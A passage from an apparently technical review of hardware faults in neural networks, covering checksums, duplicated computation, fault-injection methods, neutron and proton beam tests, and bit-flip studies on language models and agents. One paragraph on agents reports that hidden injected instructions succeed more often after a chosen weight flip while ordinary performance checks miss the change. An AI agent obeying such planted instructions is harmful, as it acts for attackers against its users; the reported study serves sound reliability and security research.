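| FT-CNN | Yes, Intel Xeon CPUs | 4% to 8% more time | Corrected simulated errors in one row or column |
| Arithmetic-intensity-guided ABFT | Yes, T4 GPU | 4.6% more time in a small network, 3.5% in a large one | Not measured |
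| V-ABFT | Yes, Huawei's Ascend 910B | 12% more time for matrix multiplication | All flips in the top four exponent bits, few in the lowest |
| FT-Transformer | Yes, A100 GPU | 13.9% more time for attention, 4.7% for whole models | 92.5% of errors in matrix products at a BER of 10^-7 |
| ReaLM | No | 1.4% more area, 1.8% more power | Deliberately ignores errors it judges harmless |

### Doing the work twice

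Software can also detect errors through instruction duplication. The compiler writes each arithmetic instruction twice, assigns the two results to separate registers, and adds code to compare them before the program uses them. This works for any calculation, including activation functions, which ordinary checksums do not cover. But if the program loads a wrong number from memory and gives it to both copies, the results will match and the comparison will miss the error.

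Duplication is slow on chips that are already busy. Gao and colleagues put its overhead at over 200%. Kosaian and Rashmi repeated the GPU's matrix operations and found that storing a second set of results took up so many registers that fewer threads could run at once. A version that needed fewer registers still added more than 70% to the running time for the largest matrices. Zhao and colleagues say that instruction duplication has to be optimised for each application and type of hardware.

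Repeating only part of the work takes less computation but misses some errors. *TrainSDC* (2026), which deals with errors during training, recomputes the steps that produce the queries and keys for attention. This caught every error injected directly into those steps. Together with a second check, it caught 71% of the errors injected across the whole forward pass (the part of each training step that computes the model's output) in one language model and 63% in another.

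Running a whole inference twice and comparing the outputs requires no access to the kernels or the weights, so it is possible even with a sealed product. On one device it takes twice as long, and if the outputs differ, a third run can usually show which is right. The comparison is simplest when healthy hardware gives exactly the same output every time. Khosla found that the T4 did so in all 44 test cases, but warns that this may not hold for other GPUs or software versions.

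Two runs on the same device catch most transient errors in arithmetic, since a particle is unlikely to cause the same error twice. They miss faults that stay in place:

- A weight that has flipped in memory is wrong in both runs.
- A broken multiplier can make the same mistake with the same numbers. If it returns 40 for 4 × 8, the 50 in the worked product becomes 58 both times.
- A design bug affects both runs in the same way.
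- An intermittent fault may last through both runs.

A checksum is more likely to detect the broken multiplier. The row check multiplies different numbers, 3 × 11 and 4 × 15, so it is unlikely to produce a matching error even if it uses the same multiplier.

Running the second inference on another device catches flipped weights and broken multipliers, as long as each device has its own copy of the weights. This adds little time but needs twice the hardware, and a disagreement does not show which device is wrong. Two identical chips can share a design bug, which is less likely with chips of different types. Different types round differently, though, so the software has to allow small differences or compare only the final answers.

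An owner who cannot afford a dedicated second device could recheck one inference in a hundred on a shared device. If a fault corrupts every answer, these checks would find it after about 100 inferences on average, but they would miss 99% of one-off errors.

### Checksums compared with changes to the model

In the earlier cat-and-dog example, range restriction missed the wrong activation of 3.5 because it was within the normal range. A checksum that uses stored weight sums would detect this error, as long as the error is larger than the rounding tolerance.

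ABFT also needs no retraining and no record of normal activations. Liu and colleagues describe ABFT designs as generally independent of the network. Once a developer has written a checked multiplication kernel, every network that uses it gets the same protection. However, the kernel often has to be rewritten for another chip, while a protected model can move with little change. FT-Transformer, for example, adds up every eighth column because one NVIDIA instruction distributes a matrix among threads in that pattern. New operations may also need new mathematics, as the exponentials in softmax did.

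Developers may also be unable to edit the kernels. NVIDIA publishes the source code of CUTLASS, the matrix library that Kosaian and Rashmi modified, but not that of its standard library, cuBLAS. A developer who can edit only the network can still add a simple check to a layer. In the worked product, the developer would give B a third column, 11 and 15, so that the layer also outputs the expected row sums, 41 and 93. A later operation can compare these with the actual sums. Because this check uses the outputs after they have been rounded, on a 16-bit network it would miss many of the smaller errors that a check inside the kernel could catch.

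## Do results from simulated bit flips hold on real chips?

Most of the evidence for model-level protection comes from tests on working chips. Ahmadilivani, Hoang and others changed some of a network's numbers while it ran, then measured its accuracy. Their results apply to real faults only if real faults produce similar wrong numbers. Several groups have checked this by injecting faults closer to the circuits or by putting chips in particle beams, and the protections have often done worse than in the original tests.

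### Where to inject a fault

| Where the fault goes in | What the test captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | How the network reacts to wrong numbers | How a chip fault turns into wrong numbers, and most crashes |
| Instructions on a real GPU | How an error spreads through the real kernels, including crashes from bad addresses | Faults in parts that no instruction can reach, such as schedulers |
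| A simulated circuit | Faults in any wire or gate in the simulation | Whole networks, which take too long to simulate |
| A chip in a particle beam | Faults wherever the beam lands, at a measurable rate | Where in the chip the error began |
| A machine that is already defective | Genuine defects under real work | Any fault that the machine does not happen to have |

Changing weights or activations takes a few lines of PyTorch and works with any chip. To inject faults into instructions, researchers often use NVIDIA's NVBitFI, which rewrites a program's machine code so that a chosen instruction returns a wrong result. Chai and colleagues also injected faults at the instruction level when testing language models. A single injection into a large network can take several minutes, as Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via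 Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*.

Simulating the circuit is far slower. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 480,000 hours, or about 55 years, for testing one configuration of matrix multiplication.

A neutron beam produces faults quickly. In one set of tests, about 3.5 million neutrons hit each square centimetre every second, compared with 13 an hour at sea level. But beam tests are costly, need special facilities and are hard to repeat, as *TreeFI* (2026) points out. Researchers can also observe few signals inside the chip during irradiation, so they learn little about how a fault spreads, according to *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*.

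Defective machines are the most realistic source of faults but are hard to get. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy machines running the same training job. The errors occurred unevenly over time, in a different pattern on each machine.

A compromise is to simulate parts of the circuit and then replay the resulting errors in software. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues simulated stuck bits in NVIDIA's H100 design and recorded over 6,000 error signatures, which describe the bits that changed, the size of the change and its pattern. In one example, a fault in a tensor core damaged 3 × 3 patches of a matrix, flipping the same bit in every wrong value. In another, a fault in a cache line damaged a whole row. The researchers then injected such errors into 7,664 training runs. The simulation does not show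 where in the model or at which training step an error would occur, so they inferred this from how GPUs and training operate.

The choice of method matters enough that, as *BitIR* (2026) notes, conclusions about resilience can shift materially with it.

### Single flips compared with a neutron beam

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) compared injected faults directly with beam results. They irradiated V100 GPUs running YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects in pictures. They called a silent error critical if it changed the objects detected, and tolerable if it changed only the underlying numbers. About 21% of the silent errors were critical in the 16-bit version of the network, and 27% in the 32-bit version.

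The researchers then tried to reproduce these shares with NVBitFI, using four kinds of error:

- one flipped bit in the result of an instruction
- a random value in place of the result
- random values in all 32 threads of a warp, a group of threads that the GPU runs together
- zeros in all 32 threads of a warp

The warp errors imitate a fault in the GPU's scheduler, which can disturb all 32 threads at once. A mixture of all four kinds of error came close to the beam results. In the 16-bit version, the mixture produced 3.53 times as many critical errors as single flips alone, and in the 32-bit version it produced 8.66 times as many.

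To save time, the researchers tested injected errors only on pictures that had already led to critical errors in the beam test. Such pictures may be unusually easy to disturb, which makes the close match less convincing. The gap between single flips and the mixture does not have this weakness, because both tests used the same pictures.

Tests on matrix multiplication suggest why simulated single-bit flips underestimate the damage from real faults. Flipping a bit in one instruction's result always produced one wrong number in the output matrix, while a neutron strike usually produced several, sometimes in a rectangular block, because it had disturbed something that many threads share.

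ECC did little against these larger errors. On an older GPU, the K40, turning on ECC for the caches and registers cut silent errors in three networks by 14% to 22%, but did not reduce the critical ones. The researchers aimed the beam away from the K40's main memory, so the result does not apply to weights stored there.

### A faulty arithmetic unit changes the ranking

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, examined whether the injection method also affects which protection looks best. They tested three image classifiers, LeNet5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18, with three protections that limit activations:

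- Ranger clips activations to the bounds recorded on clean data.
- Adaptive Clipper replaces ReLU with a function that has a lower and an upper limit, then retrains the network.
- Swap ReLU6 limits activations to 6 and applies the limit straight after each convolution, before the normalisation step that usually comes between them. The network then needs further training.

The researchers simulated permanent faults on an RTX 3060 Ti by holding one bit at 0 or 1 whenever a particular thread used it. They did this for registers in 10,496 runs and for the inputs and outputs of arithmetic units in 1,536 runs. These instruction-level tests took about 96 hours on a workstation. For comparison, they also flipped single bits in stored weights, which took about three hours on a cluster.

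Flips in weights caused critical errors in at most 10% of runs and never crashed the program. Instruction-level faults caused critical errors in up to 31% of runs. They also caused crashes or hangs (DUEs) in up to 47.5% of runs, a rate reached with register faults in MobileNetV2. Most DUEs came from illegal memory accesses.

Part of this gap comes from the type of fault, not the injection method. A stuck bit can corrupt a value every time the program uses it, whereas the comparison involved one flip in one weight. Esposito and colleagues therefore counted how often each stuck bit changed a value, converted the count to a bit error rate, and ran more tests with bits in the model flipped at that rate. The table gives the accuracy for the group with the higher error rates, up to 10^-5.

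| Network | Location of the errors | Unprotected | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | Weights | 75.54% | 95.01% | 76.35% | 93.50% |
| LeNet5 | Arithmetic unit | 86.20% | 91.63% | 90.51% | 91.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | Weights | 66.56% | 72.45% | 81.63% | 69.37% |
| MobileNetV2 | Arithmetic unit | 34.32% | 49.11% | 60.63% | 68.47% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 30.66% | 41.26% | 30.64% | 43.92% |
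| ResNet-18 | Arithmetic unit | 67.27% | 50.35% | 71.70% | 42.53% |

For ResNet-18, Ranger was the best protection against errors in weights but the worst against a faulty arithmetic unit, where accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than with no protection. One possible reason is that Ranger's clipping runs on the same faulty GPU. Chance may also play a part, since each average covers only the arithmetic-unit faults that happened to reach this error rate.

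Swap ReLU6 went from worst to best on the same network, but it lowered ResNet-18's fault-free accuracy from 88.14% to 72.80%. Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper also increased the share of DUEs in ResNet-18, by about 10% and 11% respectively.

The results are less clear for MobileNetV2. In their results section, Esposito and colleagues name Swap ReLU6 as the best protection against weight flips and Adaptive Clipper as the best at reducing critical errors from instruction-level faults, but in their conclusion they reverse the two. Ranger gave higher accuracy than either with a faulty arithmetic unit. The evidence that the ranking depends on the injection method is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking.

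### Five protections on five networks

A larger comparison from the same department in Turin, *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025), added two networks designed for small devices, MnasNet and SqueezeNet. It also added two protections, a median filter that replaces each value entering a layer with the middle of three neighbouring values, and software TMR applied to every neuron.

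The researchers went back to corrupting model values, but used patterns meant to resemble hardware faults. In one test, they flipped one of the 13 highest bits of a 32-bit weight. In the other, they corrupted activations in blocks, because a GPU splits a matrix multiplication into tiles and a faulty arithmetic unit affects only some of them. They took the error rates for the blocks from earlier instruction-level tests. At the highest setting, they corrupted 4% of the values in 4% of the blocks. That is 0.16% of all values, although the paper gives the rate as 16%.

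Range restriction (Ranger and Adaptive Clipper) did best overall, improving accuracy in four of the five networks at the highest rate of block errors. The researchers estimate from operation counts, not timed runs, that Adaptive Clipper adds at most 3.52% to the running time and Ranger at most 7.54%, compared with almost 200% for TMR.

Each protection had some poor results:

- Ranger slightly increased MnasNet's loss of accuracy at the highest rate of block errors, from 51.75% to 52.94% of the fault-free value.
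- Ranger and Adaptive Clipper barely changed the share of weight flips that were critical in MobileNetV2, which already limits its activations to 6.
- Swap ReLU6 made ResNet-18 more sensitive to flips in the highest exponent bit of a weight. The loss of accuracy rose from 39.53% to 49.99%.
- With the median filter, three of the five networks could not learn well enough to be useful.
- TMR masked every weight flip, because each copy had its own weights, but block errors still lowered LeNet5's accuracy from 98% to about 75%.

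According to the paper's summary, range restriction masked up to 58.23% more faults. That figure is for Adaptive Clipper on LeNet5, and most of those faults had changed the network's scores without changing its answer. The share of critical errors fell by much less, from 3.31% to 0.85%.

Which method ranks higher also depends on the measure. In ResNet-18, the median filter cut the share of critical weight flips from 9.87% to 1.06%, while Ranger cut it only to 8.68%. But the median filter lowered the network's fault-free accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, and Ranger did not lower it. With flips in the highest exponent bit, the network was about equally accurate with either method, at roughly 65%.

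### What a broken gate does to the output

For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, researchers at NVIDIA, Duke University and the University of Rochester simulated the gates of a data-centre GPU to find out which wrong values a defect produces. To make this feasible, they reduced the GPU to two of its streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. They ran 63 small programs, such as additions and matrix multiplications, with one bit stuck at 0 or 1 in each run.

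The simulations took over three million hours of computing. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption and 28,000 in a detected unrecoverable error (DUE) or a hang. The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values.

| Wrong value in the output | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another valid number | 48.31% |
| Infinity | 0.62% |
| NaN | 0.39% |

Many of the zeros came from faults in the control logic that prevented an operation from running. The output memory then kept its initial contents, which were zeros in these programs. A real network often reuses memory without clearing it, so the same fault might leave old activations there instead.

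Fewer than 40% of the cases with flipped bits involved only one bit. Exponent bits flipped least often, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the exponent circuits. The wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because the GPU processes data in groups.

Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output, while faults in arithmetic units usually corrupted much less. The table gives shares of wrong values, not of faults, so control faults strongly affect its figures.

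### Would a bound catch these errors?

The gate-level study did not test range restriction, but its figures suggest that a bound that catches only large values would probably miss well over half of the values that a permanent GPU fault corrupts. Zero is within the normal range of almost every activation, so a bound would let it through. That leaves at most 49% of the wrong values that could exceed a bound. Many of these would also be within the normal range, because most of the flipped bits were in the fraction, where an error changes a number by less than a factor of two.

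Some of the missed errors would do little harm. For example, YOLOv3 tolerated zeros in a whole warp much better than random values. Bounds may therefore stop a larger share of harmful errors than of all errors. But a network is less likely to tolerate a control fault that wipes out half of a multiprocessor's output.

Spare copies can also fail to correct a value wrongly set to zero, because the correction layer designed by Ahmadilivani and colleagues passes on the smaller of two values in the normal range.

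The gate-level researchers accept that bit flips in memory are a fair model of transient faults, but not of permanent faults in logic. A particle that hits a stored weight can flip its highest exponent bit as easily as any other. The resulting activation is enormous, and a bound on activations works well against it. Flipping bits in weights is therefore a reasonable test for a device without ECC, but a poor one for a GPU with a broken arithmetic unit.

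### A network designed around observed faults

DieHardNet, by Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues, is a protected image classifier based on the kinds of error seen in beam tests. Its designers started from a standard network, ResNet-44, and made four changes:

1. They replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which limits activations to 6.
2. They moved this function so that it comes straight after each convolution, before the normalisation step.
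3. They trained the network with simulated faults.
4. They added a filter for NaN, which ReLU6 lets through.

The change of order helps the training with faults. The normalisation step rescales activations using averages it learns during training. If this step comes before the limit, the enormous values from simulated faults distort those averages. Limiting the activations first prevents this. Swap ReLU6, one of the protections tested in Turin, is based on an earlier version of the same design.

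In each training step, the software picked a convolutional layer at random and damaged its output for 75% of the images. Damaging the output for every image prevented the network from learning. The errors became larger as training went on, and the software introduced about 3.75 million of them in total. Introducing the errors made training take up to 30% longer. Training with single wrong values did not help, but training with blocks of them worked as well as training with a mixture of single values, lines and blocks.

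The first test injected similar errors into activations. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost on average.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-44 | 18.20 | 16.38 |
| With ReLU6 | 10.60 | 13.55 |
| With ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 9.35 | 11.76 |
| With ReLU6 and the new order | 7.73 | 10.48 |
| With all three | 5.92 | 7.46 |

The NaN filter made no difference here because these errors never produced NaN. Without faults, the complete network was 91.31% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.23% for the original. This test favours DieHardNet because the network was trained on the same kinds of error.

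The researchers then made over 10,000 instruction-level injections, 2,000 for each version, mixing single flips, random values, zeros and warp errors. The share of injections that changed the network's answer fell from 10.65% to 0.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.53% to 1.80% on CIFAR-100. The total share of silent errors hardly changed, so the faults still altered the network's scores but rarely changed its answer.

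The hundredfold improvement on CIFAR-10 is imprecise because it is based on only two critical errors in 2,000 injections (0.10%), so the true improvement could be as small as thirtyfold. The sixfold improvement on CIFAR-100 is based on 36 critical errors and is more reliable.

### DieHardNet in the beam

The neutron tests lasted 50 hours. The researchers take the beam to be about 10^8 times as intense as natural radiation at sea level, so the exposure was equal to more than 570,000 years of natural radiation for one GPU. A fleet of 570,000 GPUs would receive about the same number of neutrons in a year.

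| GPU | ECC | Critical errors in the original network for each one in DieHardNet |
|---|---|---|
| Quadro P2000 | Not available | 3.53 |
| RTX A2000 | Off | 1.19 |
| RTX A2000 | On | 2.7 |

DieHardNet did better on both GPUs, but by much less than in the instruction-level tests. Those tests corrupted only the results of floating-point instructions, while the neutrons could also hit caches, schedulers and other control circuits. This probably explains much of the difference.

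The protection also increased the number of places where a neutron could cause an error. On the RTX A2000, the NaN filter increased register use by 16.4%. With ECC off, DieHardNet had about 35% more tolerable errors than the original network.

Turning ECC on reduced silent errors but caused more crashes. The rate of DUEs rose 3.13-fold for the original network and 2.19-fold for DieHardNet. With ECC on, about 73% of the DUEs were double flips that ECC had detected.

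The researchers published only relative failure rates because they regard the actual rates as commercially sensitive. A safety engineer therefore cannot tell from the paper how many critical errors to expect per billion hours. They tested only the complete DieHardNet in the beam, so the separate effect of each change on real hardware is unknown. As in the 2022 study, the researchers aimed the beam at the processor and away from the main memory, so they did not test flips in weights stored there.

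The paper's comparison with other methods lists DieHardNet as covering 93.22% of critical errors. In the paper's beam results, the same figure is how much rarer critical errors were than tolerable ones in DieHardNet on the RTX A2000 with ECC. Compared with the unprotected network on that GPU, DieHardNet reduced critical errors by only 63%.

DieHardNet needs no special hardware, and its paper reports no increase in running time. But a developer has to train the network from scratch, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it.

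### A whole board in a proton beam

In the proton test that left a classifier outputting "bird" 39 times in a row, Memon and colleagues irradiated a board with the open-source accelerator Tensil and no added protection. They used a narrow beam aimed at the main chip and a wider one that also covered the external memory. All nine failures (seven interruptions and two cases of wrong outputs) began under the wider beam, although it delivered 45% of the exposure.

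The memory, which had no ECC, might have caused this pattern, but so might accumulated radiation, because the board had already absorbed more of it by the time the wider beam was tested. The sample is also small, with only three interruptions at the energies where Memon and colleagues used both beams. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance ranged from 1.6% to 46%, depending on how they read some ambiguous records.

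They could rule out some explanations for the repeated "bird". For example, the accelerator was not repeating its last correct answer, because that was "dog". A damaged constant in the last layer, a stuck circuit, or a damaged instruction stream that skipped layers could have produced the pattern. A researcher could imitate the damaged constant by flipping a bit in the model, but could not imitate the skipped layers that way. Limiting activations in earlier layers would not help with the damaged constant, though a second copy of the last layer might.

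The test covered one board, one network and ten images. Memon and colleagues kept records of the answers for only 62 of the 92 blocks of inferences, and most of the missing records were from the higher energies, where the wrong answers occurred.

They also recorded only the predicted class, which can hide most errors. In an earlier neutron test that they cite, Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on a similar chip 5,985 times and also checked the output numbers. The predicted class was wrong in 46 runs, and in another 2,886 the class was right but the numbers were wrong.

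Memon and colleagues suggest regularly running inputs with known answers through the accelerator, so that a failure like the repeated "bird" could last only until the next check. They did not test this or any other protection.

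## Does model-level protection work for large language models?

Engineers developed most model-level protections for image classifiers, which are small and give one answer per input. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 200 times the size of the VGG-16 in the earlier tests, so copying, retraining and fault simulation take far more computing. A language model also generates its answer one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong token can change everything after it.

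The model stores the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it does not have to process the whole text again for every new token. A corrupted entry stays in the cache until the answer is finished, and every later token may depend on it.

Bounds on activations are also harder to set, because language models produce a few very large activations even when there is no fault. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a layer of Vicuna-7B in which most values are close to zero but a few are in the thousands. A bound high enough to allow these large values also lets through many errors, but setting the values to zero can make a correct answer wrong.

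### When and where an error does harm

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B). They tested the models on thirteen tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In each run they flipped one bit, either in an activation to imitate an arithmetic error or in a weight to imitate a memory error.

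They distinguished three stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the prompt and fills the KV cache. In the second stage it generates the first token, and in the third it generates the rest of the answer. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Stage in which the bit flips | BoolQ, activation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, activation | HumanEval, weight |
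|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 83.71% | 83.71% | 42.43% | 42.43% |
| Prefill | 82.81% | 82.05% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| First token | 79.47% | 83.12% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| A later token | 83.71% | 83.71% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

The first token matters so much in BoolQ because it is the answer, and later errors cannot change it. In HumanEval, later errors can matter, but the test probably understates their effect because the models could write up to 512 tokens and many of the flips came after the program was complete.

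Errors did the most harm in the last three or four of a model's roughly 30 blocks, each containing an attention layer and a few other layers. Earlier errors pass through more layers that can dampen them. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the down-projection, a matrix multiplication that condenses a long list of activations into a shorter one. Errors there cut Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 76.78%.

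Flips in the KV cache did less harm than flips in weights, lowering accuracy by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points on ARC, a set of science questions. But the effect varied between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with flips in one layer's cache and 73.33% with flips in the next layer's.

Fault tolerance also depended on the number format. Huang and colleagues rank 8-bit integers as the most tolerant, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768 in float16 but 1.7 × 10^38 in bfloat16. Float32 has the same range as bfloat16, but only one bit in 32 can cause an error this large, compared with one in 16.

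### Four remedies in software

Huang and colleagues propose four remedies that need no new hardware. The first is mixed precision, which runs the down-projections in 8-bit integers and keeps the rest of the model in float16. When errors occurred in the first token, this raised Phi's accuracy from 81.76% to 83.01% on ARC and from 79.35% to 81.74% on BoolQ. But without errors, it lowered accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39% on ARC and from 84.00% to 82.93% on BoolQ.

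That is a poor trade on a healthy GPU. If an error hits the first token in a share q of answers, mixed precision improves the average on ARC only when

1.25q > 0.81(1 − q)

so q has to exceed 39%. On BoolQ it has to exceed 31%. A model that already runs in 8-bit integers gets the protection without any further loss.

The second remedy applies ABFT checksums only to matrix multiplications whose output is no longer than their input. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while checking less than a third of the matrix arithmetic. Huang and colleagues estimated the overhead from operation counts and did not time it.

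The third remedy generates the first token twice. After the normal prefill, the model uses the stored KV cache to compute the first token again, and starts over if the two tokens differ. This detected 82.20% of the activation errors that lowered accuracy and added 3.37% to the time before the first token appears. An error in the KV cache or a flipped weight affects both attempts, so the two tokens may still match. The test did not include flipped weights. The method also does not protect the tokens after the first.

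The fourth remedy adds worked examples to the prompt. With errors in the first token, Phi's accuracy on ARC rose from 78.46% with no examples to 81.76% with ten, while its accuracy without errors was fairly stable. But the main ARC tests already used ten examples, so this is not an improvement on the results above. Very long prompts can lower accuracy.

### Bounds from the first token

Ranger, which works well for image classifiers, hardly helps language models. It limits only the outputs of activation functions, and many harmful errors arise in layers not followed by one. Sun and colleagues found that Ranger lowered Llama2-7B's share of wrong answers on mathematics problems by only 0.28 percentage points.

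Recording bounds in advance is also slow, taking up to 217.5 hours on an A100 with 20% of the training data. The training data may not be available, and bounds recorded on other kinds of text made 1.09% to 1.81% of correct answers wrong even without faults.

FT2 instead records new bounds for every answer:

1. Before use, the developer picks the critical layers, which are those whose output reaches the next matrix multiplication without first passing through an activation function or a scaling step.
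2. While the model generates the first token, FT2 records the lowest and highest value in each critical layer and replaces any NaN with 0.
3. It doubles these bounds.
4. For the remaining tokens, it clips values to the bounds and again replaces NaN with 0.

If a layer's highest value during the first token is 6, the bound is set to double that, 12. A healthy value of 9 later in the answer passes unchanged, while a faulty value of 32,768 is reduced to 12. The doubling is necessary because one token is too small a sample. Without it, the bounds clipped so many healthy values that Qwen2-7B gave more wrong answers than with no protection.

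Sun and colleagues tested FT2 on seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion weights, using over 11 million fault injections. FT2 cut the share of wrong answers by 92.92% on average, to 0.25%, close to the 0.20% achieved with bounds from training data. It increased running time by 3.42% on average and 8.91% at most.

FT2 has no bounds to apply while it generates the first token. Sun and colleagues consider the risk of errors at this stage negligible, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. The difference comes largely from the tasks. Sun and colleagues generated 60 or 180 tokens per answer, and the first was often a word such as "the". Both teams used the mathematics problems in GSM8K, where Huang and colleagues also found that activation errors in the first token had little effect on Phi, lowering its accuracy from 83.03% to 82.90%. When the answer is a single word, FT2 does little more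 than remove NaN values.

FT2 also depends on the fault being brief. If a weight is already wrong when the answer begins, the abnormal activations it causes raise the bounds, and FT2 treats them as normal. The tests did not cover this case because Sun and colleagues assumed that ECC protects memory and that each answer has only one arithmetic error.

### Crashes and plausible mistakes

Bounds help only if the program keeps running. In instruction-level tests on an A100, Chai and colleagues counted 200 silent data corruptions in 18,000 runs with one flip each, or about 1%. About 22% of single-flip runs ended abnormally in their main test, so crashes, which an operator can at least notice and rerun, outnumbered wrong answers by roughly twenty to one.

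Errors were most likely to cause a wrong answer in the last layer, which scores every possible next token. In Qwen3-0.6B, over 18% of the disturbances that reached this layer's output changed the answer, compared with generally 3% to 6% for attention layers. FT2 and the selective checksums both focus on layers inside the blocks and leave out the last layer.

Chai and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks. The larger model was less reliable in 11 of the 18 comparisons.

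Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, examined what the wrong answers look like. They flipped bits in the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at bit error rates from 10^-12 to 10^-4, and had them solve competition mathematics problems or write programs. They sorted the bad outputs into four types:

- fluent text with faulty logic
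- text that drifts from one language into another
- answers that stop too early
- strings of meaningless tokens

At low error rates, most bad outputs had faulty logic. As the rate rose, the mathematics answers began to mix languages or stop early, and finally became meaningless. The programs changed more abruptly, and above an error rate of 10^-9, all of the corrupted programs were meaningless.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a flip rate of 10^-9 means about 112 flips on average, about seven of them in a highest exponent bit. At 10^-12, about nine runs in ten have no flips, so most of the faulty logic at that rate probably comes from the model's ordinary mistakes. A larger model receives more flips at the same rate, which may partly explain why some of the larger models failed sooner.

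### Agents that can try again

An agent is a language model that acts through other programs, for example to send a message or switch on a light, and then receives the result. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) used three models with 27 to 30 billion weights to compare over 2,400 normal agent runs with over 4,300 in which two bits of one randomly chosen weight had flipped.

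Such a double flip is realistic on a GPU without ECC, whereas SECDED would detect it and the program would end.

In the smart-home tasks, the flips lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% and increased its average output length by 51.3%. Most of the extra length came from token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. Across all three sets of tasks, runs with token storms produced 96% of the extra tokens.

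The agents sometimes recovered from a badly formed command by detecting that nothing had changed, or by checking the command against the required format, and then trying again. Depending on the model, 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs with such an error still completed the task. No agent recovered from a token storm, because the test software ended a run when the model produced no valid action.

Other errors were harder to notice, such as a correctly formed command with the wrong number. Flips can also make an agent easier to manipulate. Attackers can hide instructions in the messages or documents that an agent reads, and on average the flips hardly changed how often such attacks succeeded. But Rubey and colleagues chose one harmful flip in Qwen3.6-27B and repeated all the security tests with it. The attackers' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the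 messaging program Slack. The agent's success at its proper tasks did not fall, so ordinary performance checks would have missed the change.

In a separate test, the share of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% with Qwen3.6-27B but fell slightly with the other two models. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

### Training a model to expect errors

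In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models with up to about a billion weights on simulated faulty hardware. The simulation set random groups of four numbers in the matrix multiplications to zero with probability p, during both training and use.

They measured how much of a model's capacity survives by finding a fault-free model that performs equally well:

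L(0, η, D) = L(p, N, D)

L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of weights in the model with faults, D is the number of training tokens, and η is the size of the equivalent fault-free model. If a faulty model with a billion weights performs as well as a fault-free one with 600 million, η/N is 0.6.

As the models grew, η/N fell at first, then rose beyond a certain size. If the protection had come from storing more and more copies of the same information, the ratio should have kept falling. McCourt and colleagues suggest that the larger models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code, and they conjecture that a fixed share of the capacity would survive at any size. Their largest models were too small to test this. Models trained with faults also needed more data to reach the same performance.

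Models trained without faults did much worse when errors appeared during use. At high enough error rates, more training data made their predictions worse.

The simulated chip checks its own arithmetic after every four multiply-and-add steps and discards any group that fails, so the model never receives a value of 10^38, only missing contributions. McCourt and colleagues also assumed that everything except the main matrix multiplications was free of faults. Training alone would not give a model the same protection on an ordinary GPU, because a GPU does not turn its arithmetic errors into zeros.

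### Faulty machines in a training fleet

Training takes far longer than answering a question and uses many more chips, so silent data corruption (SDC) becomes a practical problem. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to SDC during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated one SDC event every week or two during Gemini's training.

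The same paper examined 15 faulty machines. On the worst one, nearly 3% of the values leaving the attention layers were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. The gradient tells the training program how to change the weights, and the largest error measured in it was 5.1% of the correct gradient's size.

During initial training, the loss was similar on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights gradually became different. Fine-tuning an existing model also went well on most of the faulty machines, but on some the loss suddenly jumped, and in some cases the weights were ruined. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a machine is healthy. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty machines, reports that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

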